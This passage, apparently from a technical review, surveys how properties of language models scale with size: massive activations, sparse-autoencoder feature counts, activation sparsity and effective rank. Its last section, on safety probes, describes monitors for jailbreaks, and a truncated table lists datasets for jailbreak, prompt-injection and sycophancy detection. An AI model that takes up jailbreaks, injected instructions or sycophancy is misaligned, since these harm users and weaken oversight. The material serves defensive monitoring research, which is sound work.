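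The team also fitted a curve with five constants to the ratio's path during training, separately for each of 188 layers, and tried to predict the constants from the architecture alone. Their predictions of the constant for the ratio's final level had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the constant that mainly determines when the ratio peaks, R² was only about 0.06. The test held out layers rather than a larger model, so it does not show that the method would work on a bigger Pythia.

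McClendon and colleagues have since found that weight decay affects the size of the peak. In a model with 51 million parameters, the largest activation peaked at a height roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the weight decay strength, so a quarter of the weight decay gave about twice the peak. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that weak weight decay makes compression more harmful. It also suggests that a useful forecast would need the training settings as well as model size, though nobody has yet tested the relation between weight decay and peak height on a large model.

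Such forecasts seem unable to predict which coordinates will carry the massive activations. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in the random seed for training. The three coordinates with the largest activations were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

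## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can count outlier dimensions directly, but features are harder to count because nobody knows their directions in advance. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with more and more latents on the same activations, then check how accurately each SAE reconstructs the activations and which concepts have their own latent. If both stopped improving beyond a certain number of latents, that number would be a natural estimate of the number of features. Two SAEs from 2024, with 16 million and 34 million latents, showed no such limit.

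### Reconstruction error and dictionary size

At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. Their SAEs keep only the k largest latents on each token, so the researchers could vary k separately from n, the total number of latents. They measured error relative to a baseline that always predicts the average activation. An error of 1 means that the SAE does no better than this baseline. For GPT-4, the errors followed a joint law:

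L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted constants were α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. With k fixed, the first term is a power law in n with the exponent β_n + γ ln k. The second term is a floor that no number of latents can remove. The formula gives these values for two settings of k:

| Active latents (k) | Exponent of n | Error floor | Error with 1 million latents | Error with 16 million latents |
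|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

This formula gives no dictionary size at which the SAE has found every feature, because each doubling of n shrinks the first term by the same proportion. The floor may come from unstructured noise in the activations, which Gao and colleagues suggest would be very hard for an SAE to model.

A lower error does not necessarily mean that an SAE has found more features, either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active latent. It would have a latent for every possible vector and would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

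The law's form seems to carry over to other SAEs better than its constants. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted an extended version of the law to SAEs with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. The fit was close (R² = 0.978), but its error floor at k = 32 was about 0.08, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4.

Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For SAEs on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break, because if it continued, each latent would receive almost no training signal. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models the number of distinct activations separately from the total number that the SAE processes, since repeated examples bring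 diminishing returns.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the model under study, comparing SAEs with k fixed at 32 on different models in the GPT-4 series. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their exponent was worse, so adding latents reduced the error more slowly. Because the models shared an architecture and training setup, this is a cleaner comparison across sizes than most.

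The obvious explanation is that larger models have more features, but they might instead have the same number and use more of them on each token. With k fixed at 32, the SAE would then have to leave out more of the active features, and its error would rise. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how the number of active features per token changes with model size. The setting k measures neither this nor how many of the model's own neurons are active.

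### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked at which concepts a dictionary contains. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model released that year. Some latents were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents was 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which therefore had about 12 million live latents.

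To check whether a concept had its own latent, the team gave the model a short text naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. The team checked 100 to 200 concepts each for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

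The SAEs nearly always had a latent for common concepts but seldom for rare ones. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the three SAEs, this threshold was a little less than once per 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues inferred that representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with about a billion live latents.

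That inference concerns a dictionary about 80 times larger than the largest they tested. It also predicts only what a larger SAE would find in the same model. All three SAEs came from one model, so they provide no evidence about how many features a larger model would have.

A model can represent a concept even when the SAE has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They point out that a model can represent a concept by combining others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

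### Feature counts in four models

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports feature counts for models of different sizes. An ordinary SAE uses activations from one layer. For each token, Zeng, Fu and colleagues use gradients to estimate which layer matters most to the model's next-token prediction, then train a single SAE on the activations from the selected layers. They counted a latent as an interpretable feature if its activation exceeded 15 and it had at least four active contexts in 10 million tokens of text.

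| Model | Latents | Active latents (k) | Features counted | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grows 16-fold and the feature count grows about 32-fold. Zeng and colleagues concluded that larger models contain more separable factors. A power law fitted to the smallest and largest models has an exponent of ln(32.4)/ln(16), or about 1.25. Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters gives 14,022 × (70/8)^1.25, or about 210,000 features.

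The method could not produce such a count. Every dictionary in the table has eight latents for each dimension of the residual stream. Llama 3.1 70B's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so its dictionary would have 65,536 latents, and the method could not count more features than that.

The exponent also depends heavily on the choice of models, because the two end points come from different families. The two Llama models alone give an exponent of 0.47 and a forecast of about 39,000 features at 70 billion parameters. The two Qwen models give 1.30 and about 260,000. A power law fitted to the three smaller models predicts about 20,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, which is 42% too high. Assuming the same count as for Qwen2.5 7B gives a more accurate prediction, only 6% too low.

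Some of the growth in the count may also come from the larger SAEs, because Zeng and colleagues scaled both the dictionary and k with the width of the model. The fixed cut-off of 15 may add to the growth too. The method rescales each activation vector so that its squared length equals its number of dimensions, which is 896 in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. If each of the SAE's directions has a length of 1, as is usual for this type of SAE, a latent with an activation of 15 contributes 225 to the squared length. To pass the cut-off, a latent would then have to account for about 25% of the total in the smallest model but only 5.5% in the largest. This could help explain why 99.9% of the smallest model's latents were active at some point but only 6% counted as features.

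Even for one model, the count depends on the type of SAE. On Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary single-layer SAE with the same number of latents gave 2,916 features instead of 5,319. Changing the text corpus or tripling the training data made much less difference, with counts between 5,300 and 5,654.

The word "interpretable" should also be read with some caution, because the count uses only the cut-off and the number of contexts. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated how coherent the examples were for a sample of 100 features, giving an average score of 4.44 out of 5. However, Shi and colleagues describe work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches a feature of the model.

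### Keeping the SAE's settings fixed

A fairer comparison would use the same SAE settings for every model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) likens counting features to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. It tested networks with 64 neurons on tasks where the number of meaningful features had a known limit. The count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was suitable, but with a weak penalty it kept growing because the SAE split features into spurious parts. The paper concludes that absolute counts depend on the SAE, but that comparisons between networks are meaningful if the settings are identical.

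*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents and k = 20 to ten language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It measured persistence, or how long a latent's activity tends to carry over from token to token. Median persistence generally rose with model size. The rank correlation was 0.927, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by persistence and by size gave exactly the same order. A larger model would therefore probably have higher persistence, but the rank correlation can't be used to predict how much higher.

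Enlarging the model and the dictionary together is a problem because their effects can partly cancel. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the share of latents that respond to only one token fell with model size (exponent −0.51) but rose with dictionary size in GPT-2 small (exponent about 0.3). The model-size exponent is uncertain because it comes from only three data points.

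Fixed settings, however, can lead to an undercount of features in larger models. A dictionary large enough for a small model may be too small for a large one, and the count cannot exceed the number of latents.

### Latents that tile one curved feature

Counting latents as features also only works if each new latent represents something new, which Templeton and colleagues found is only sometimes true. Their larger SAEs had latents about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest one. But a single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

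*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also found that reconstruction and interpretability scores generally improved as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. However, most designs showed more absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops responding to some examples because more specific latents respond instead.

The most serious objection to counting latents comes from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025). Some features may need several dimensions and lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle. The circle fits in two dimensions, but an SAE can lower its loss by giving each small arc its own latent. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on an artificial circle, the loss kept improving until dozens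 of latents covered it, so counting latents would have counted one feature as dozens.

To work out how much this could distort a count, they modeled an SAE as dividing N latents among features. The i-th most common feature appears with probability proportional to i^−(1+α). If it receives n_i latents, its remaining loss is proportional to n_i^−β, so extra latents reduce the loss more slowly when β is small. Total loss is lowest when n_i is proportional to i^−g, where g = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

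If β is larger than α, then g is below 1 and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, then g is above 1 and the most common features take a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size. The number of features found then grows only as N^(1/g). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, multiplying the number of latents by ten would multiply the number of features found by only about five.

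A single curved feature can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. One of their speculative estimates of α, based on scaling laws for language-model loss, is between 0.07 and 0.34. Those values would put SAEs in the range where latents pile up on common features.

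There is also evidence that the problem is not severe. Real features usually vary in strength, so their activations would fill a thick shell rather than a thin surface. On artificial data of this kind, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against their concern. Heavy tiling would also make a large share of latents point in almost the same direction, but they did not find this in open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model.

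### Agreement between dictionaries

If latents were arbitrary pieces of larger structures, separately trained SAEs would be unlikely to find the same ones. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs with 16,384 latents on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, changing only the random starting point. The test matched the latents of two SAEs in pairs and averaged the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions. The average was 0.80 for SAEs that keep only the k largest latents. Earlier work had found an overlap as low as 30% for standard SAEs.

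Agreement averaged 0.51 for the rarest group of latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Larger dictionaries mostly add rare latents, so the ones that raise the count are also the least reproducible.

On artificial data with a known number of features, agreement was highest, at about 0.97, when the dictionary had one latent per feature. In other tests, it was 0.77 with twice as many latents as features and 0.60 with a tenth as many. In principle, researchers could count features by training pairs of SAEs at several sizes and finding the size where agreement peaks. But in a language model with a very long tail of rare features, every practical dictionary might be too small to reach the peak.

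In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a model's representations have a definite set of basic features, which they call atomic. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few atomic features, each with its own direction. They then prove that an SAE with a suitable k recovers the most common of these features and that larger SAEs recover progressively more. The guarantee is fairly weak. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i², an SAE with m latents is guaranteed to recover only a number of features proportional to the square root of m. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

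They used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents to test the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method of finding the main directions in data, the figure was at most 15%.

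The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return in larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues found examples, such as a latent for words beginning with "a". The decline disappeared when they raised k in the smaller SAEs to match the largest, so splitting may result partly from setting k too low.

These findings make it less likely that latents are arbitrary, but they do not resolve the objection about curved features. That objection concerns the latents that large SAEs add, while the matches show only that large SAEs keep most of the directions that small ones found. The proof also assumes that every feature is a single direction. Agreement between SAEs on the same model does not show that an SAE would transfer to a larger model.

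### Superposition as an explanation of the loss law

A theory of how features share dimensions might let researchers predict how many features models have without training an SAE on every one. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) offer such a theory to explain why loss falls so regularly with model size. They trained toy networks to compress many features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them, and varied the weight decay to control how strongly the networks used superposition.

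With weak superposition, a network stores only the most common features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as m^−(α−1), where m is the number of features stored. The exponent therefore depends on the data, and the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

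With strong superposition, a network stores all the features, and the loss comes from interference between their overlapping directions. For random directions in a network of width m, the squared overlap (the square of their dot product) averages 1/m. Since the loss depends on squared errors, it also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. In the toy networks, this held for a wide range of frequency distributions. The exponent changed, to about 2(α − 1), only when rare features were much less frequent than common ones.

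Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After they allowed for a part of the loss that does not depend on size, loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as m^2.52 and loss fell as a power of that number with an exponent of 0.35, which implies an exponent for width of 0.88 ± 0.06.

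The toy networks also suggest a limit on the number of features. About m²/2 directions could remain nearly perpendicular in m dimensions, and any further features overlapped more. If the same were true of a whole language model, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, could hold about 8 million nearly perpendicular features, and one of 8,192 dimensions about 34 million. A model could use fewer features than this, or more with greater interference. The estimated capacity of Llama 3.1 8B is about 600 times the ScopeSAE count.

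Even if loss falls exactly as 1/m, we cannot infer from this how many features a model has. Once features greatly outnumber dimensions, the typical overlap between features depends on the width and hardly at all on how many there are. Models with very different numbers of features could therefore show the same trend.

Shi and colleagues also caution that the measurements of overlap cover only the language-model head, so they do not establish what causes loss to fall across the rest of the network. Tokens are convenient to use as features because the vocabulary is known, but the features that SAEs are used to find in the middle layers may not behave the same way. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature frequencies.

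Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the loss from processing in the transformer layers. They expect this loss to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers seem to have increased depth more than width. A forecast based only on width may therefore be less reliable for the largest models.

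## Activation sparsity and effective dimension

Published results conflict on whether larger models are sparser, partly because "sparse" has several meanings in this research. One meaning is that a small share of neurons is active on a token. This share might seem easier to forecast than the number of features, because researchers can count neurons without training a sparse autoencoder. It also matters in practice because software that skips inactive neurons can run a model faster.

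### Four measures of how much of a layer a model uses

In most current models, each MLP neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other. The product sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed direction to the MLP's output. With the activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, many neurons contribute nothing on a given token, and sparsity can be defined as the share of zeros. Most current models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which turn negative numbers into small non-zero ones, so counting zeros would show almost no sparsity in these models.

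A more general measure is the share of neurons that a model doesn't need on each token. Researchers find this share by skipping the neurons that contribute least until performance falls by a set amount, such as 1%.

Sparsity can also mean that a probe needs only a few neurons to detect a particular property. This kind of sparsity describes how the model represents that one property and gives little information about what share of the model's neurons are active.

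Effective rank measures how many directions a layer's activations use over many tokens. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each is active alone on a quarter of the tokens. Three-quarters of the neurons are inactive on any one token, but the activations use four directions equally, so the effective rank is 4. If all four neurons are instead always active and rise and fall together, the effective rank is 1. A trend in sparsity therefore doesn't have to appear in effective rank.

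### A limit that barely changes with size

In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, once with ReLU and once with SiLU. They skipped the neurons that contributed least, allowing the same relative error in every layer, until perplexity rose by 1%, and counted the rest as active. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the share of neurons counted as active was 61% lower than the share with non-zero activations.

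They measured the active share at many points in training and fitted a curve for each activation function:

ReLU: active share = exp(b − c × D^α) + A₀

SiLU: active share = A₀ − c / D^α

D is the number of training tokens in billions, and A₀ is the share that the model would approach with unlimited training data. The share falls during training with ReLU and rises with SiLU. The fitted limits were:

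| Parameters (billions) | Limit with ReLU | Limit with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 | 7.8% | 38.2% |

Luo and colleagues concluded that the limit depends only weakly on size. To check this, they trained a 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model on nearly 800 billion tokens. Its fitted limit was 6.5%. The average limit of the five smaller ReLU models, 7.0%, would have been a good forecast. A power law through the smallest and largest of those five would have predicted 8.4%, so the slight upward trend in the table was misleading.

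The path to the limit is much less regular. In the ReLU models, the exponent α rose from 0.10 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.33 at 1.2 billion, and larger models approached their limits more slowly. According to the fitted curves, the smallest model would have 6.7% of its neurons active after 100 billion tokens and the 1.2-billion-parameter model 9.2%. About a third of that gap would disappear with unlimited training, so comparing the two models at that point would overestimate the lasting effect of size.

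The result also depends on the models' shape. The five sizes had similar ratios of width to number of layers, between 48 and 56. When the team varied this ratio in a 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU model, the active share rose steadily until the ratio reached about 114, then stayed near 8%.

### Larger released models can do without more neurons

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, studied models that companies had already released. For each token, they kept just enough of the largest activations in a layer to make up a chosen share of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. They defined critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which a model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy, and averaged it over nine tasks.

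In Gemma 3, the critical sparsity of the MLP neurons rose from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. In Llama 3, it rose from 44% at 1 billion to 52% at 8 billion. The pattern was less regular in Qwen2.5, with 47% at 0.5 billion, 71% at 3 billion, 61% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 66% at 32 billion.

The forecasts below are a simple test of extrapolation from these figures. They come from a straight line fitted to critical sparsity against the logarithm of model size, leaving out each family's largest model.

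| Largest model | Forecast | Measured | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.8% | 74.1% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 71.7% |

The forecast is very good for Gemma 3. For Llama 3 it is no better than assuming no change from the next smaller model, and for Qwen2.5 it is worse.

Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 is irregular because its width and depth do not always increase together. The 7-billion-parameter model is wider than the 3-billion one but has 28 layers instead of 36, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that models that are wide relative to their depth are less sparse. That finding does not explain the drop in sparsity from 14 to 32 billion parameters, since the larger model has the same residual-stream width and more layers, although its MLPs have twice as many neurons per layer.

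Instruction tuning also affects critical sparsity. It raised the figure for Gemma 3 27B by 10 percentage points, to 84%, while the pretrained 12B and 27B models differed by less than 5 points.

### How far the definitions explain the disagreement

Larger models were sparser in both studies, although the studies' conclusions suggest more disagreement about direction. The active share fell only slightly with size in Luo and colleagues' SiLU models, where each doubling of size added about 0.75 percentage points of sparsity, compared with 2.5 to 5 points in the released families.

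Some of this gap could come from the choice between perplexity and accuracy. Perplexity changes whenever the model's probabilities for the correct tokens change, but multiple-choice accuracy changes only if the model's top answer changes. If a larger model favours the right answer by a wider margin, it can lose more neurons before its accuracy falls, even if its neurons are no less active. When Luo and colleagues skipped enough neurons to raise perplexity by 5%, average scores fell by 0.5 points on common-sense questions but by 2.2 points on reading comprehension.

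Besides using different definitions, the two studies differ in their models and training data. Luo and colleagues estimated a limit for unlimited training data in models of similar shape, while the released models varied in shape and had finished training on different amounts of data. The released models were also up to 27 times larger than Luo and colleagues' largest SiLU model. Neither team applied both measures to the same models, so it is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

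Szatkowski and colleagues also measured effective rank in Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The effective rank divided by the number of dimensions in the layer fell as models grew, which they interpret as greater redundancy. The total number of directions in use may still have grown. The MLPs in Gemma 3 27B have 3.1 times as many neurons per layer as those in Gemma 3 1B, so even if the normalised rank had halved, the larger model would have used about 55% more directions.

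Part of the fall could also be an artifact of the calculation. The team computed effective rank separately for each batch of text, and effective rank cannot exceed the number of tokens in the batch. If the batches had fewer tokens than the layers had dimensions, this limit would be a smaller share of a larger model's width.

### How many neurons represent one property

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked how many neurons a probe needs to detect a property of the text. They trained probes for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and limited each probe to between 1 and 256 neurons. They scored the probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. If a single-neuron probe does nearly as well as a probe with many neurons, the model represents that property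 sparsely.

On average, larger models represented properties more sparsely, but the pattern depended on the property:

- Programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupation, tended to become sparser with size. Some of these properties had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models.
- Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" changed little.
- Some very simple properties of the text were sparser in the smallest models.

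Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes that have opposite effects on how many neurons a probe needs as models grow. Small models have already learned the common properties, while larger models learn rarer ones and can give them their own neurons. A larger model may also split a broad property into several specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model.

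A forecast of the average would therefore predict any one property poorly. A single-neuron probe also doesn't show how much the model depends on that neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons specific to French text. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### Soft rank and hard rank

Effective rank itself has more than one definition, and the definitions can grow at different rates. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, compared two of them. They collected an MLP's activations over many tokens and calculated how much the activations varied along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i, then:

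soft rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

hard rank = 1 / Σ p_i²

If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, both ranks are 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the soft rank is 2.6 and the hard rank is 1.9. The hard rank is lower because squaring the shares gives more weight to the dominant direction.

Jha and Reagen trained LLaMA-style models at three base sizes. For each, they made the MLPs one to eight times as wide as the residual stream and kept the rest of the design fixed. They then fitted power laws of rank against MLP width:

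| Base size (millions of parameters) | Exponent, soft rank | Exponent, hard rank |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 |
| 130 | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 |
| 250 | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 |

For the 130-million-parameter model, doubling the MLP width multiplies the soft rank by about 2.1 (2^1.07) and the hard rank by about 1.5 (2^0.60). Jha and Reagen conclude that widening an MLP mostly adds directions with little variance, while the number of dominant directions grows slowly. MLPs eight times as wide as the residual stream had 6,144 dimensions, a soft rank of 1,257 and a hard rank of 53.

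The hard-rank exponents are very uncertain. At 70 and 250 million parameters, their ranges include zero, which would mean no growth. Still, extrapolation works moderately well for the 130-million-parameter model. Power laws fitted to the four narrowest versions, which are up to four times as wide as the residual stream, predict the ranks at eight times that width. The predicted soft rank of about 1,540 is 23% too high, and the predicted hard rank of about 45 is 15% too low. Assuming that both ranks stayed the same from four times to eight times would have given values less than half the measured ones.

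These power laws describe what happens when only the MLPs become wider, which is not how developers usually build a larger model. The exponents show no steady trend across the three base sizes. They also depend on design details. For example, moving the normalisation layers from before each module to after it lowered the soft-rank exponent of the 130-million-parameter model from 1.07 to 0.82.

### Changing only the optimiser

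Changing the training algorithm can matter even more. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (May 2026), Jha and Reagen repeated the experiment on GPT-2-style models with a base size of 160 million parameters, using the same data and range of widths but different optimisers. The hard-rank exponent was 0.29 with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, and 0.82 with Muon, which spreads each update more evenly over the directions of a weight matrix. Doubling the MLP width would therefore raise the hard rank by 22% with AdamW and by 77% with Muon. On rare tokens, the exponents were 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon.

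When Jha and Reagen doubled the number of training steps for the AdamW models, the exponent fell from 0.29 to 0.03, which suggests that too little training was not the reason it was low. The longer-trained models had about the same perplexity as models trained with a third optimiser, Dion, whose exponent was 0.50. Two sets of models can therefore have almost the same loss while their hard ranks grow at very different rates, so an accurate forecast of loss would not be enough to forecast hard rank.

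The experiments with Dion also suggest that the number of directions each update can change is a cause. Dion has a setting for this number, and reducing it to an eighth of its highest tested value lowered the exponent for rare tokens from 0.88 to 0.40, close to the AdamW result.

The difference between optimisers persisted at a base size of 350 million parameters, where the exponent over all tokens was 0.46 with AdamW and 1.21 with Muon. Both values are well above those at 160 million, so results at the smaller size predicted which optimiser would have the higher exponent but not the exponents themselves. Some of the fits are also weak, with an R² of only 0.34 for the AdamW power law at 160 million parameters.

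### Predicting effective dimension without fitting anything

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made a much more accurate prediction in September 2026. It concerns a different kind of dimension, which depends on how changes in a model's final vector affect its next-token probabilities. Some directions in this vector matter a great deal and others hardly at all. If λ_k measures the output's sensitivity to a small change along direction k, the effective dimension is

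N(α) = Σ λ_k / (λ_k + α)

where α is a chosen threshold. A direction far more sensitive than α counts as almost 1, and one far less sensitive counts as almost 0. With sensitivities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a threshold of 0.1, the effective dimension is 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.5.

The sensitivities are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the output Fisher matrix, which has a simple structure. The language-model head holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Picozzi first standardises these vectors. If u_a is the standardised vector for token a, p_a is the token's probability in the current context, and ū is the average vector weighted by probability, then the matrix is

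H = Σ p_a (u_a − ū)(u_a − ū)ᵀ

Each token adds one term with a single direction and a strength of q_a = p_a × ‖u_a − ū‖². If the directions were perpendicular, the eigenvalues would equal these strengths. Picozzi therefore sorts the strengths from largest to smallest and uses them in place of the eigenvalues. This needs no fitted constants and takes less computation than calculating the eigenvalues.

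The real directions overlap, so the method is only approximate. The strengths always add up to the same total as the eigenvalues, and Picozzi proves bounds on how far the leading eigenvalues can differ from the strengths. The method failed in artificial tests where the token directions were strongly aligned.

Picozzi settled the design using Pythia and GPT-2, then tested it on nine models from five other families: BLOOM, GPT-Neo, Mamba, Qwen2 and RWKV. The models had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters and included two non-transformer families, Mamba and RWKV. For each model, Picozzi fixed the predictions for 64 new text contexts before calculating the true eigenvalues. The typical error in effective dimension, as a share of all available directions, was between 0.027 and 0.052 in each family. A simpler prediction that gave every direction the same sensitivity had errors 6 to 8 times as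 large.

A later comparison of 14 models suggests that the token probabilities matter most. A version that used only the probabilities, ignoring the differences between token vectors, predicted effective dimension more accurately in all seven model families. If a model gives most of the probability to a few tokens, few directions have much effect on its output.

Picozzi achieved this accuracy by using each model's own probabilities and token vectors, which a known formula connects to the effective dimension. No such formula gives the soft or hard rank of a middle layer, where developers can change the coordinates of the activations without changing the model's output. Picozzi also did not test predicting a larger model from a smaller one. A safety team could not use the method before training, because it would not yet have the new model's probabilities.

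There are some signs that the property could be forecast across sizes. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the leading sensitivities fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so the tenth was about a tenth of the first. Picozzi also proves that two models' average counts must be close if both models predict text almost as well as possible. The proof covers a simplified count based only on probabilities, Σ p_a / (p_a + α), and limits the average difference between the models to

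2(√ε₁ + √ε₂) / α

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the amounts by which their losses exceed the lowest possible loss.

This guarantee is too weak to give a forecast for current models. The simplified count cannot exceed 1/α, so for two models with equal excess loss, the limit is informative only if that excess is below 0.0625 nats. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would be 0.27 nats above the minimum.

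## The error of safety probes on larger models

Safety teams often monitor models with safety probes, which are linear probes or other small classifiers trained to flag harmful or dishonest text. They are popular because they need little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, while adding almost no computation.

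Wu and Wei tried to forecast a probe's error, 1 minus AUROC, from model size and the number of labelled examples. Of the attempts covered so far, theirs is designed most like a forecast of loss. They fitted formulas, left larger models out of the fit and compared their forecasts with simpler predictions.

### Six datasets of near-identical pairs

Existing safety datasets were too easy for this purpose. Wu and Wei trained a classifier on 14 public ones using only which words each text contained, and it reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of them, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B scored at least 0.90 after training on just 32 examples, which left little room to observe improvement.

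They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label. For example, one text states that a man served in the United States Army (true), and the other states that he served in the United States Marine Corps (false).

| Dataset | Difference between the two texts |
|---|---|
| Truth | Whether a stated fact is true |
| Sycophancy | Whether the claim that the assistant agrees with is false |
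| Policy violation | Whether the policy clause shown with some content is one that the content breaks |
| General harm | A few words that make a harmful request harmless |
| Jailbreak | The same few words, inside a jailbreak prompt or a simple code |
| Prompt injection | The same few words, inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an email |

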